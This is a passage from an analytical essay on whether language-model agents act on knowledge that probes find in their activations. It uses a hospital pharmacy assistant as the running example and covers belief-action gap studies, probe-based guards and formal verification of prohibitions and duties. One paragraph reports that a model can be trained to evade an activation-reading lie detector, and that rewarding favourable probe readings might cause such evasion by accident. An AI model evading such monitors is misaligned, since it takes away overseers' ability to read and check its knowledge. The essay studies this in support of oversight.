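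Oracles also give no measure of confidence in their answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), further training can leave an oracle unable to report some concepts that are present in the activations. An oracle therefore seems less suitable as a knowledge algorithm than a probe, which at least gives a number that the hospital can compare with a cut-off. Oracles are more useful for exploring what a model has learned when nobody knows what to ask.

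### Passing the reading to the agent or to a guard

A probe's reading belongs to the observer unless someone feeds it back to the assistant, as Sun and colleagues did with their tool-use probe.

Some studies have done something similar with facts. Gekhman and colleagues had a program choose whichever of the 1,000 sampled answers the probe ranked highest, which raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, as it would be for a question with only two possible answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model will choose. The first probe was more accurate than the model's own choices. According to Villuri and colleagues, the method then adjusts the activations while the model is running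 to bring its choice into line with its knowledge. This makes the correction part of the computation that produces the answer, so the outside reading comes about as close as it can to being the agent's own.

This solves the ownership problem but not the soundness problem, because a false "Yes" is still false after the software copies it into the input record. The assistant may also ignore the copied answer. A guard can act on the reading directly, but the rule then concerns what the model and probe know together.

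A guard could also compare the reading with the assistant's answer and refer the prescription if they disagree. Villuri and colleagues report that a model with 4 billion parameters misjudged 82 of the 1,200 conclusions. The probe misjudged 60, including 30 that the model also got wrong. The two therefore disagreed on 82 conclusions, 52 that only the model misjudged and 30 that only the probe did. On these figures, a guard that accepted only verdicts on which they agreed would refer those 82 and accept 1,118, of which 30 would be wrong. The error rate among accepted verdicts would fall from 6.8% to 2.7%.

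The benefit could be smaller for drug pairs, since a false report in the training text would make both the model's answer and the probe's result wrong. There seems to be no published trial of a guard that permits or blocks an agent's action based on whether a probe indicates that the model knows a fact.

A hospital that tried this should avoid using the probe's readings to train the assistant. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can be trained to evade a method that reads its knowledge from its activations. That model was deliberately trained to do so, but rewarding an assistant for favourable readings could have a similar effect by accident. The hospital would also have to retest the probe, and probably retrain it, after each model update, because the probe's weights were fitted to the old activations.

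## Whether agents act on what they are found to know

Suppose a probe detects "interacts" in the pharmacy assistant's activations, and the assistant approves the prescription anyway. A guard that received the probe's output could have blocked the approval. But a rule addressed to the assistant itself, such as "If you know that the drugs interact, warn the doctor", works only if the state that counts as knowing can also make the assistant send the warning. If that state has no effect on what the assistant does, a better query procedure will not make it comply.

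Information is available if someone can extract it from the model, and it controls action if changing it changes what the model does. Three studies from 2026 compared what researchers could extract with what the models did, and all three found that the models' behavior fell short. It is less clear what this shortfall consists of.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, define the gap as the value an agent loses by its action, compared with the best action given the belief attributed to it:

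R = max over a′ of [Σ b(s) · V(s, a′)] − Σ b(s) · V(s, a).

Here b(s) is the probability that the belief gives to state s, V(s, a) is how much the agent values the outcome of action a in that state, and a is the action it took. For the pharmacy there are two states and two actions, with invented values:

| Action | Value if the drugs are safe | Value if they interact |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1 | −20 |
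| Refer | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant is 90% sure that the drugs are safe, approving is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, and referring is worth 0. An assistant that approves therefore has a gap of 1.1. If it is 98% sure, approving is worth 0.58 and the gap is zero, even if the drugs interact, because R measures only whether the action fits the belief.

R also depends on the values. If this assistant assigns a dangerous approval a value of −5 rather than −20, then approving at 90% is worth 0.4 and there is no gap. A researcher who assumes the value is −20 will report a gap that doesn't exist.

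### Moves in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, navigate a 9-by-9 grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but nothing about earlier steps. It made 3,194 decisions in 200 attempts. The researchers obtained b by using probes to read the model's position, the key and the door from its activations. They obtained V by inferring from the model's choices how much it valued each state.

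The model made some moves after written reasoning and others when it had to answer at once. The average gap between its decoded belief and its action was 0.467 without reasoning and 0.268 with it. Yet the decoded belief became less precise after reasoning. On states that the probes had not been trained on, their best guess at the position was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the match between belief and action without giving the model a more precise belief about where it was. Precision may have fallen because, by the end of its reasoning, the model is about to write down a move and has little further use for its coordinates.

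The inferred values, V, are the weak part. On states left out of the fitting, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. The direction was the same under every fitting setting they tried.

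Some of their other evidence does not depend on V. In three decisions, the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. It is hard to think of a preference that this would satisfy, but three cases are only an illustration.

They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a move, to see which one the model favoured at that point. In a subset of decisions, they asked the model at each point about six facts: the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. The favoured move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model dropped a best move for a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers were right in 66 of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the best move depends on the whole route, and a model that is right about every neighbouring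 wall can still be wrong about where the corridor leads.

### Editing text and editing activations

To find out what controls the move, Okcu and colleagues gave the model the grid from one decision together with part of its reasoning from another. The model assigned a probability of 60–67% to the move that went with that reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally made for the grid.

Adding a single sentence could also change the model's move. The sentence read as if the model had double-checked the grid and concluded that its second choice was correct. When the model had put less than 70% probability on the move it would otherwise have made, it switched to its second choice every time. When it had put at least 95% on that move, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

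Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers chose a stretch of activations that predicted fairly well how settled the model was on a move. Pushing these activations towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a push of equal size in a random direction. Replacing the whole stretch with activations from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time.

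Okcu and colleagues point out that this does not show that the information is unused, only that these edits do not control the move. The comparison also slightly favors the added sentence, which names the move to make and so works more like an instruction than a change of belief. A sentence such as "there is a wall to the left" would have been a closer test. Still, a hospital that wants a fact to influence its assistant would do better to write the fact into the input record than to adjust the assistant's activations. Unfortunately, a doctor can influence the assistant in the same way by writing a confidently worded note.

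### Missed hazards in clinical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a task similar to the pharmacy's. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, 400 patient messages and case notes, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an overdose. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. In its written answers, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). The researchers subtracted the second figure from the first and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its action.

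This subtraction mixes two kinds of measurement. The AUC involves no cut-off, while 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off. A thermometer that always reads higher for feverish patients than for healthy ones has an AUC of 100%, but a nurse who counts only temperatures of 40°C or more as fevers will miss most of them. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly and the written answers about 70%, a gap of 26 points.

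Even that is probably too large, because a program counted an answer as catching the hazard only if it contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", and the model often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. With a better list of phrases, the share of hazards counted as caught rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

The probe's score may also overstate how well it detects hazards. A physician wrote half of the cases, and 132 of these were hazardous, compared with only 12 in the other half, which were real messages. A probe that recognised only which half a case came from would have an AUC of about 83% and classify 80% of the cases correctly, which is higher than the accuracy of the model's answers. The published probe scores pool the two halves, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 98.2% comes from recognising the source of a case.

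In the more useful part of the study, Basu and colleagues tried to correct the model by intervening on its internals. Besides Qwen, they used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through thousands of labelled medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. The table shows the best result they highlight for each method, along with a control.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
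|---|---|---|
| Turning down hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Turning down random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Fixing 20 hazard-related features at high values (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing activations at layer 22 towards those of detected hazards (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same at layer 23, with a stronger push (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

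Pushing the relevant concepts worked no better than pushing random ones. The pushes helped only at high strength, and at the standard strength each lost as many detections as it gained. The counts cover only hazardous cases, so we can't tell from them whether a strong push simply made the model raise more alarms about everything. The row of zeros is odd. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but an edit that alters nothing is weak evidence about whether the features matter.

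They also suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that flags cases for a human. This monitor would be a guard in the sense used here. It requires only that the information be available, even if that information doesn't control the model's answers.

### Payoffs in simple games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) state the values in the prompt, which avoids the problem of inferring them. Three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, played repeated games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent who chose A with a fixed but hidden probability. The prompt contained the points for every combination of actions, the record of earlier rounds, and a request for a single letter.

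A probe estimated the probability of each of the opponent's actions from the model's activations. The researchers then calculated the best response, the action that would earn the most on average if the estimate were right. Suppose action A earns 6 points against A and 2 against B, while action B earns 3 against A and 5 against B. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time and B otherwise, A earns 4.8 points on average and B earns 3.6, so the best response is A.

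The best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 games. This includes games where the difference was tiny, because the researchers scored the model's play by the probability it gave to each action. They report the same conclusion when they scored only its preferred action. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play earned 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and best responses to the decoded belief would have earned 96.2% of the rest.

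Part of the loss was unrelated to beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that picks the worse action there has failed to compare four numbers in its prompt. Llama also favoured the letter A. When A was the best response, it often gave A a probability above 90%, but it gave B much less when B was best. The preference followed the letter even when B was listed first. A hospital that labels its options "A: approve" and "B: refer" could get approvals because of the letter alone.

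Sobotka and colleagues tried to strengthen the link in two ways. Pushing the activations towards a different belief about the opponent moved the model's play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt greatly changed the model's choices but did not reliably earn it more points.

### Three explanations

These results seem to show that the agents know something and fail to act on it, but there are two other possible explanations. The probe may have extracted information that the agent does not have in usable form. Under K, an eavesdropper likewise knows the contents of an encrypted message that nobody can read. Alternatively, the agent may have acted sensibly on its own preferences, which the researchers got wrong.

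Sobotka and colleagues address the worry that the model may be unable to use the information in the form the probe finds it. They argue that a linear probe performs the simplest operation that any later part of the network could perform on the same activations, so the network could also extract whatever the probe finds. The model would then need only to compare expected payoffs once. If its action instead depends on some richer state that omits this information, they think that explains how the gap arises but does not show that there is no gap. They also traced the information through the layers and found it still readable where the model forms its action, so the network had not discarded it.

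This is a reasonable definition of the gap, but it isn't enough for a designer, because training may not have given a later layer the weights to read information that it could in principle read. And for the opponent's probabilities, a simple predictor given only the game record did nearly as well as the probe. The payoff result therefore shows that the model used its prompt poorly, but leaves open whether it formed a belief and then ignored it.

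Their better argument is that the same loss appeared when they used the model's own stated estimate of the opponent instead of a probe. An agent that can state a fact has it in a fairly usable form. But the model gave its estimate in reply to a separate question, so it may have worked out the answer only because it was asked.

The main reason to doubt the grid-world figures is that the model's preferences may have been inferred wrongly, since the inferred values predicted its moves so badly. Okcu and colleagues accept that they recovered "an inferred preference structure" and not the model's true values. Mistaken preferences explain the game results less well, because the prompt stated the payoffs and said the players wanted to maximise them. A model might still not care about the points, but a preference for the letter A looks more like a defect than a goal.

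On balance, the games give the best evidence that a model can fail to act on information it can report, at least when it must answer immediately. In the triage study, the probe may well have found information the model could not use.

### An experiment that would separate them

A hospital could collect dangerous pairs for which the probe reads "interacts" and the assistant nevertheless approves. It would then run two more trials on each pair, with the same patient, instructions and time to reason. In one, it would ask the assistant whether the drugs interact. In the other, it would write "these drugs interact" into the input record and ask for the decision again. The explanations predict different results:

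| Explanation | Answer when asked | Decision with the fact in the record |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows and fails to act | Usually "yes" | Refers more often, but varies with labels and wording |
| The probe found unusable information | Often wrong or "I don't know" | Refers |
| The assistant has other preferences | Usually "yes" | Approves consistently, until someone changes the stakes |

The hospital should also vary how severe it says the consequences of a dangerous approval would be. An assistant with unusual preferences should start to refer prescriptions once the consequences are severe enough, and at about the same level of severity across similar cases. An assistant that only fails to connect the fact with the decision would not show this pattern.

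Editing the assistant's internal state from "safe" to "interacts" would test Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use and add causal evidence. If the edit changed both the assistant's answer and its decision, the state would control action as a knowledge-conditioned requirement assumes. If it changed only the answer, the assistant would be reporting something that its decisions do not depend on. A failed edit would mean little unless the same technique had already worked on something else in that model, and Okcu and colleagues had no such edit for comparison. No published study seems to run all these tests on the same decisions.

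### Stronger models

These researchers read the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly from 2024 or 2025. These models are well behind the best of late 2026. Only the leading companies can read the activations of the newer models, but anyone can compare those models' statements with their actions.

Sobotka and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 mini's play with the best responses to its own stated belief. The best responses would have earned more in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of games when a third action was added. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly showed no preference for a particular letter.

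In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the probabilities they state, using a method that doesn't require knowing the models' preferences. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a decision: diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the decision is based on the stated probability, then among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should not help predict who is ill. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset. Knowing the decision reduced the prediction error by only about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In these cases the models' decisions drew on information that their stated probabilities did not reflect, which is the reverse of the failure in the triage study.

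Preferences also seem easier to set in stronger models. Smolin and Wilder described the same trade-off to each model as a probability threshold, as penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models acted differently depending on the description, and often required more certainty before placing a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined closely, showed little of this. However, *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a second study led by Yamin in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the user's.

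Agents seem to act on what they know less reliably in longer tasks. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, and found that failures to act on known facts were the largest source of error for every strong system, including a reasoning model. Some systems failed to combine facts, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next step. One fast model identified the state of the house almost perfectly, and telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, a gain that no number of additional facts could produce.

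My best guess is that the gap is now small when a strong model faces a single, clearly posed decision with time to reason, but still substantial when an agent must notice for itself, in the middle of a long task, that it should act on a fact. Approving a prescription is the first kind of case, while remembering to warn the doctor about something in an old leaflet may be closer to the second.

### Duties and prohibitions

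The gap is most serious for duties. Suppose the assistant correctly reports 95% of dangerous interactions when asked, and acts on 80% of those it could report. It then warns the doctor about 76% of them, assuming it sends no warnings for other reasons. A hospital that tested only the assistant's answers would expect it to warn about 95%. Better probes would not change the 76%, because the losses occur after the point a probe measures.

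Under a prohibition, an assistant that fails to act on its knowledge often does no harm, since it only makes an unnecessary referral. The dangerous failure is approving without the knowledge, out of habit or because of the option's label. A guard with a reliable reading of what the assistant knows can prevent this without the assistant's help.

Software can also take over some duties, such as sending a standard warning, but not "if you know of a safer alternative, suggest it", because only the model can supply the suggestion. For duties like this, the designer can have the assistant write down what it knows before it decides, which makes the fact more likely to influence the decision. Under Soysal's account, as under the behavioural accounts of belief, an assistant whose actions could never depend on the fact would be excused. The hospital would therefore do better to make the duty depend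 on whether the assistant answers a fixed question correctly, and to count how often the action follows.

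## Whether compliance can be proved

A hospital might want a proof that the assistant obeys the specification in every situation the designer considers possible. For prohibitions, the proof can leave out the word "know".

### Prohibitions as safety properties

The following is a derivation from the definition of K. Assume that whether the agent acts depends only on its local state. Then, in the system that the agent's behaviour generates, these two rules are equivalent for any fact p:

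- The agent acts only where K p holds.
- The agent never acts where p is false.

If the agent obeys the first rule, it never acts where p is false, because K p implies p. Now suppose it obeys the second rule and acts at some point. It also acts at every other point with the same local state, because nothing else affects its action. By the second rule, p is true at all those points, so K p holds by definition.

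The second rule, "never approve interacting drugs," is a safety property, a statement that some bad thing never happens. In the four-point pharmacy, an assistant that sees only the chart line and approves at point 1 will also approve at point 2, where the drugs interact. Anyone checking the rule will find that violation without evaluating K at any point.

The local state must include everything that influences the action. If the designer lists only the chart line, but the assistant also reads the doctor's note, the assistant may approve at one point and refer at another with the same chart line. It could then approve only safe pairs and still lack K at every approval.

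The argument also covers agents that choose at random, if "acts" means "has some chance of acting". That chance is the same at all points with the same local state, so the same proof works. But a language model normally gives every next word a probability above zero. If the software samples from all of them, the assistant has some chance of approving anything, and strictly speaking it breaks the prohibition wherever K fails. The designer can avoid this by always taking the most probable answer.

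The equivalence doesn't carry over to knowledge with high probability. Suppose the rule allows approval only in local states where the drugs are at least 99% likely to be safe, and 95% of the assistant's approvals come from states with a 0.1% risk and the other 5% from states with a 15% risk. About 0.8% of all its approvals are dangerous, which looks acceptable because it is below 1%, but the 5% made in the riskier states break the rule.

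*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) generalizes the step from the second rule to the first as the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. If a task makes a condition necessary for an action, an agent that performs the task correctly must know that the condition holds when it acts. Moses extends this to groups. Agents that must act simultaneously need common knowledge of the preconditions, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Agents that must act in a fixed order need nested knowledge. For example, if a nurse may give a drug only after the pharmacist releases it, and the pharmacist may release it only after the doctor signs, the nurse must know that the pharmacist knew the doctor had signed.

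So a designer who writes "never approve interacting drugs" already requires the assistant to know that drugs are compatible before approving them. Fact (b) is still just as hard to handle. If the system includes a run in which misleading training text produced the same parameters, the assistant makes a dangerous approval in that run, and the proof fails whether or not the rule mentions knowledge.

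### Duties and algorithmic knowledge

A duty has no such translation. "Warn the doctor if you know that the drugs interact" is weaker than "warn the doctor whenever they interact", because it excuses an assistant that could not have known. Whether the excuse applies depends on runs other than the one the assistant is in. Suppose the assistant stays silent at two points where it has the same local state, and the drugs interact at only one of them. It has obeyed the duty, because it cannot tell the two points apart and so does not know that the drugs interact. If the designer then removes the point where they do not interact, the assistant does know at the remaining point, and its silence there breaches the duty, although nothing in that run has changed.

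Halpern draws a general distinction between ordinary specifications, which can be checked one run at a time, and knowledge-based ones, which are conditions on the whole system. In one of his examples, which would also suit a chatbot, an agent must answer "Yes" to a query if it knows the statement is true, "No" if it knows the statement is false, and "I don't know" otherwise. The ban on unfounded answers is a prohibition, so it reduces to a condition on single runs, that the agent never gives a false answer. The requirement not to say "I don't know" when the agent does know is a duty and doesn't reduce this way.

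A single point where the agent acts and p is false refutes compliance with a prohibition. To refute compliance with a duty, one must find a local state in which the agent fails to act and show that p is true at every point with that local state.

With algorithmic knowledge, obeying the rule "approve only if X(no interaction)" is not equivalent to approving only safe pairs. An assistant may approve only safe pairs and still break the rule, because it approves some of them when its algorithm returns "?". It may also obey the rule and approve a dangerous pair, if the algorithm is unsound. Soundness rules out the second case but not the first.

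On the other hand, X is much easier to check. A program can go through a complete log of local states and actions, run the algorithm at each step and test whether the action fits the answer. This works for duties as well as prohibitions. The test can show that the assistant acted on the algorithm's answers, but not whether those answers deserved to be called knowledge.

### A network small enough to check by hand

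Suppose a pharmacy consults two reference works. Let x₁ be 1 if the first lists a pair of drugs as safe and 0 if it does not, and let x₂ be the same for the second. A network with a single unit adds the two inputs and approves the pair if

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5.

The designer assumes that either or both works may omit a safe pair, but that they never both list the same dangerous pair as safe. That gives four possible points where the pair is safe and three where it is dangerous.

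| x₁, x₂ | Total | Network's decision | Pair could be | K(safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | refer | safe or dangerous | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | refer | safe or dangerous | no |
| 0, 1 | 1 | refer | safe or dangerous | no |
| 1, 1 | 2 | approve | safe | yes |

Running the network on the three dangerous points is enough to prove that it obeys "approve only if you know that the pair is safe". The totals are 0, 1 and 1, so it approves none of them. Filling in the last column takes more work, because it requires sorting all seven points by their inputs and checking every point in each group. Here there are four groups, but with 30 such inputs there could be more than a billion.

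The network also happens to satisfy the duty "approve if you know that the pair is safe". Now suppose the designer learns that the first reference work never lists a dangerous pair as safe, and removes the dangerous point with inputs 1, 0. The pair is then safe whenever the inputs are 1, 0, so K(safe) holds there, and the network breaks the duty by referring the pair, even though its weights haven't changed. Doubling the weight on x₁ would fix this, since 2x₁ + x₂ reaches 1.5 only for the inputs 1, 0 and 1, 1.

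Whether the network violates the duty also depends on what counts as its local state. The original network adds its inputs, so it treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) alike. If the local state is the total rather than the pair, a dangerous pair is still possible when the total is 1. K(safe) then fails, so the network does not violate the duty. For a language model, choosing between the input record and the activations as the local state raises the same problem on a far larger scale. The choice makes no difference for a prohibition, as long as the local state determines the action, because the equivalent safety property doesn't refer to local states.

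### Retraining and narrower deployments

An agent's knowledge also depends on its own policy and those of others, since these determine which runs can occur. Suppose a drug is safe only for patients with healthy kidneys, and the assistant approves it only after seeing a normal kidney test. The assistant's approval in a patient's chart then guarantees that the patient's kidneys were healthy at the time. If the developers retrain the assistant and the new version skips the test for patients under 40, an approval in such a patient's chart no longer guarantees healthy kidneys, so K fails where it used to hold.

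Other agents' policies matter in the same way. If a screening program stops every dangerous prescription before it reaches the assistant, a prescription's arrival is enough for the assistant to know that the drugs are compatible, so an assistant that approves everything it receives obeys the prohibition. If someone loosens the screening program, the assistant starts to break the prohibition even though its parameters haven't changed.

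A proof of compliance therefore covers only one combination of policies, and no longer holds when any of them changes in a way that matters. For a prohibition, the hospital has to prove the same safety property again for the new combination. A duty is harder to handle, because retraining changes what the duty requires as well as what the assistant does. If a developer retrains the assistant to act wherever K held for the old version, K may hold in different places for the new one.

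The computer scientist Beverly Sanders observed in 1991 that a statement proved about a knowledge-based program can become false when the starting conditions are narrowed, so a proof for all patients may not carry over to a narrower group. An ordinary program with an ordinary specification doesn't have this problem, because narrowing the starting conditions only removes runs. Halpern's small program, which adds 1 to y whenever the agent knows that x = 0, shows how this happens. If x may start at any value, y never equals 1. If the designer narrows the starting conditions to x = 0, the agent knows that x = 0 and adds 1 to y, so y does equal 1.

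Halpern replies that the result depends on what it means to meet a specification under a given condition. Sanders considered only the system with all the starting states that satisfy the condition. If the program must instead meet the specification for every subset of those states, it will still meet the specification when the condition is narrowed, because the requirement already covers the smaller set.

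He also argues that the properties lost under Sanders's definition should be lost. In one of his examples, three machines in a line each pass on the first machine's value unless they know that their neighbour already has it. The second machine normally sends the value to the third. If the designer stipulates that the first and third machines always start with the same value, the second knows that the third already has it and doesn't send it. The property "the second machine eventually sends a message to the third" no longer holds, but losing it does no harm.

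His other example, which is harder to dismiss, shows that giving agents more information at the start can leave them knowing less later. In the puzzle about muddy foreheads, the father says that at least one child is muddy, and all the muddy children eventually work out that they are muddy from the others' answers to his repeated question. If the father instead says that child 1 is muddy, the other muddy children never work this out about themselves. Child 1 now answers "Yes" at once whether or not the others are muddy, so the answer gives them no information.

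A trained network with fixed parameters is an ordinary program, so a hospital that has proved a prohibition for all patients can rely on that proof in the children's ward. It can't do the same with a proof about a duty, because narrowing the set of patients may give the assistant new knowledge, as happened with the two-input network when the designer removed a point.

### What researchers have verified

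Researchers have proved safety properties of small neural agents. Many of these proofs rely on networks whose units output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. Such a network is piecewise linear, so a program can translate the network and a few steps of its environment's behaviour into linear inequalities with some yes-or-no variables. A solver then searches for values that violate the property. If none exist, the property holds for every input in the specified range.

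Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues had used this approach to check single neural agents against statements about branching futures. Their paper *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* extends it to groups of agents. These agents perceive through neural networks and choose actions with ordinary control logic. The formal model extends the one that Fagin and colleagues use to define K.

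The test case was two aircraft on a possible collision course. Each had an advisory system of nine networks, each with seven layers of 45 units. Every second, the system advised the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chose between two accelerations. One question was whether the first pilot had a strategy that would put at least 100 feet of vertical distance between the aircraft after a given number of seconds. Looking one second ahead took less than a second of computing time. Looking three seconds ahead took the fastest method between 0.7 seconds and 17 minutes, depending on which of four starting positions was tested. Looking four and five seconds ahead took under 10 seconds for two of the starting positions, but no method finished within an hour for the other two.

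Hosseini and colleagues verified agents with memory, whose networks had one or two recurrent layers of 8 to 32 units. In a simulated moon landing, they checked whether an agent with two layers of 32 units would keep the lander's tilt below a limit after a given number of steps. With the loosest limit, the check took 0.1 seconds for one step, 56 seconds for five and 453 seconds for ten. The best earlier method took about 1,784 seconds for ten steps.

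It has been proved that a program can always settle questions about a fixed number of steps, but that no program can settle every question about an unlimited future. One way to solve some of these unlimited cases is to find a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. If the property holds throughout that set, it holds forever. This technique has been used to prove that one agent, with two layers of 16 units, would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely. The proof applies to a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics, because the true equations contain sines and cosines.

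Neither specification language contains the operator K, but prohibitions don't need it because of the equivalence derived above. "Climb only if you know that the other aircraft is below you" becomes "never climb when the other aircraft is not below you", which these tools could check over a few steps if the model recorded the relevant action. A duty would need K or some other way of comparing runs.

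The absence of K also limits what the aircraft result shows. Akintunde and colleagues allow a strategy to make different choices in situations that look the same to the pilot. A proof that the pilot has a strategy therefore shows that a good choice exists in every situation, but the pilot may be unable to tell which choice it is.

### Tools that do handle knowledge

For ordinary programs, automatic checks of K already work well. Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022), in *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a list of the variables that each agent can see. They translate "agent a knows α" into a statement without K:

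∀n (φ → α).

Here n stands for the variables that agent a cannot see, and φ defines which combinations of values are possible. The formula means that α is true for all hidden values that fit φ. A standard solver can then check the result. The programs may contain knowledge tests, and the statements may be about what one agent knows about another's knowledge.

This was tried on a protocol called the dining cryptographers. Several cryptographers have finished dinner, and either one of them or their employer has paid. They want to find out which without exposing a colleague who paid. Each neighbouring pair tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces a bit computed from the two coins they can see and whether they paid. Each coin affects two announcements, so it cancels out when the announcements are combined, and the result reveals only whether one of the cryptographers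 paid.

The main requirement of the dining cryptographers protocol is that a cryptographer who did not pay either knows that nobody at the table did, or does not know who did. Because part of this requires the cryptographer not to know something, it doesn't reduce to a safety property. Checking the requirement took 0.05 seconds for 10 cryptographers and 31 seconds for 50, and did not finish within 10 minutes for 100. Checking a simpler statement, that a cryptographer knows the result is correct, took 1.27 seconds for 200.

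In principle, one could combine this method with the piecewise-linear encodings. Over a fixed number of steps, a small network and its environment can be written as a finite set of linear constraints, and a check for K would put the quantifier "for every point with the same local state" in front of them. Such checks are still decidable, but they are generally harder than a search for one bad point.

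*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) applies a knowledge operator to learned classifiers, but the operator describes what an observer knows, not what the classifier knows. Each possible world is a dataset on which someone might test the classifier. K φ means that φ holds for every dataset that an observer with given powers of observation can't tell apart from the present one. Kawamoto uses the logic to state precise requirements for accuracy, robustness and fairness, for example that a classifier fails on at most 5% of the data, but offers no method for guaranteeing that a classifier meets them. A hospital could use this language in its acceptance tests, but the language would not help it express a condition on the agent's own knowledge, such as "if you know that the drugs interact".

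### The distance to language models

The largest of these agents has a few thousand units. Even Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters and about 131,000 activations per token. Its layers also multiply activations by one another, so the model isn't piecewise linear, and a proof that approximated it as such would have to bound the approximation's error. Hosseini and colleagues say their formulation could accommodate some larger architectures with memory, such as Mamba, but their experiments used only simple recurrent layers.

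The number of steps is as serious a problem as the size. In the moon landing, going from five steps to ten multiplied the proof time by about eight. If each additional five steps did the same, a proof covering 100 steps would take longer than the age of the universe. A language model takes several hundred steps to write a page of reasoning, one for each token.

Even with faster solvers, a proof would need a model of the environment. The aircraft's designers can use the equations of flight to work out which positions can follow which. For the pharmacy, someone would have to describe everything a doctor might write and, if the model allows the pharmacology to vary, every training text that a different pharmacology could have produced. If a prescription is safe in one possible world and dangerous in another, and the assistant cannot tell the two apart, it must either refer the prescription in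 both or risk approving it where it is dangerous. This limit applies to trials as well as proofs.

A much more modest proof is possible today. Suppose the pharmacology is fixed, the hospital's software puts each pair of drugs into the same sentence with nothing else in the input record, and the model always gives its most probable answer. The hospital can then run the model on all 1,999,000 pairs of its 2,000 drugs. At one second per pair, this would take about 23 days on one machine and would prove by exhaustion how the frozen model behaves on those inputs. To prove that the assistant never approves a dangerous pair, the hospital would also need a list of all the dangerous pairs, and a guard with that list could block them without any proof about the model.

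## Whether compliance can be tested in trials

A hospital that cannot prove its assistant obeys a rule can still put the assistant in a range of situations and count how often it breaks the rule. The wording of the rule determines what the tester must know. To test "act only on what your evidence settles", the tester must know what the assistant observed and what else could have produced the same observations. To test "assert only what you believe", the tester must find out what the assistant believes. For "answer only if you are at least 75% confident", the tester needs only an answer key to compute a score.

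### Acting on what the evidence settles

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The request assumes that only one reservation matches that name. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents check such assumptions before they act.

They define an agent's evidence as the set of states of the world that could have produced what the agent has observed. The evidence settles a claim if K holds for it, with the agent's observations as its local state. It refutes a claim that is false in every one of those states, and leaves any other claim open. An action is licensed if every claim behind it meets at least one of these conditions:

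- The evidence settles the claim.
- The agent has asked the user about the claim, and the user has confirmed it or authorised the action anyway.
- The agent tells the user about the doubt while the user can still undo the action.

An agent may thus act without K, as long as the user learns in time that the agent lacks it. In the pharmacy, a search for Maria Lopez might return a chart that reads "no allergy" when two patients have that name. The assistant may approve the prescription once it has ruled out a second Maria Lopez or the doctor has said which patient the prescription is for.

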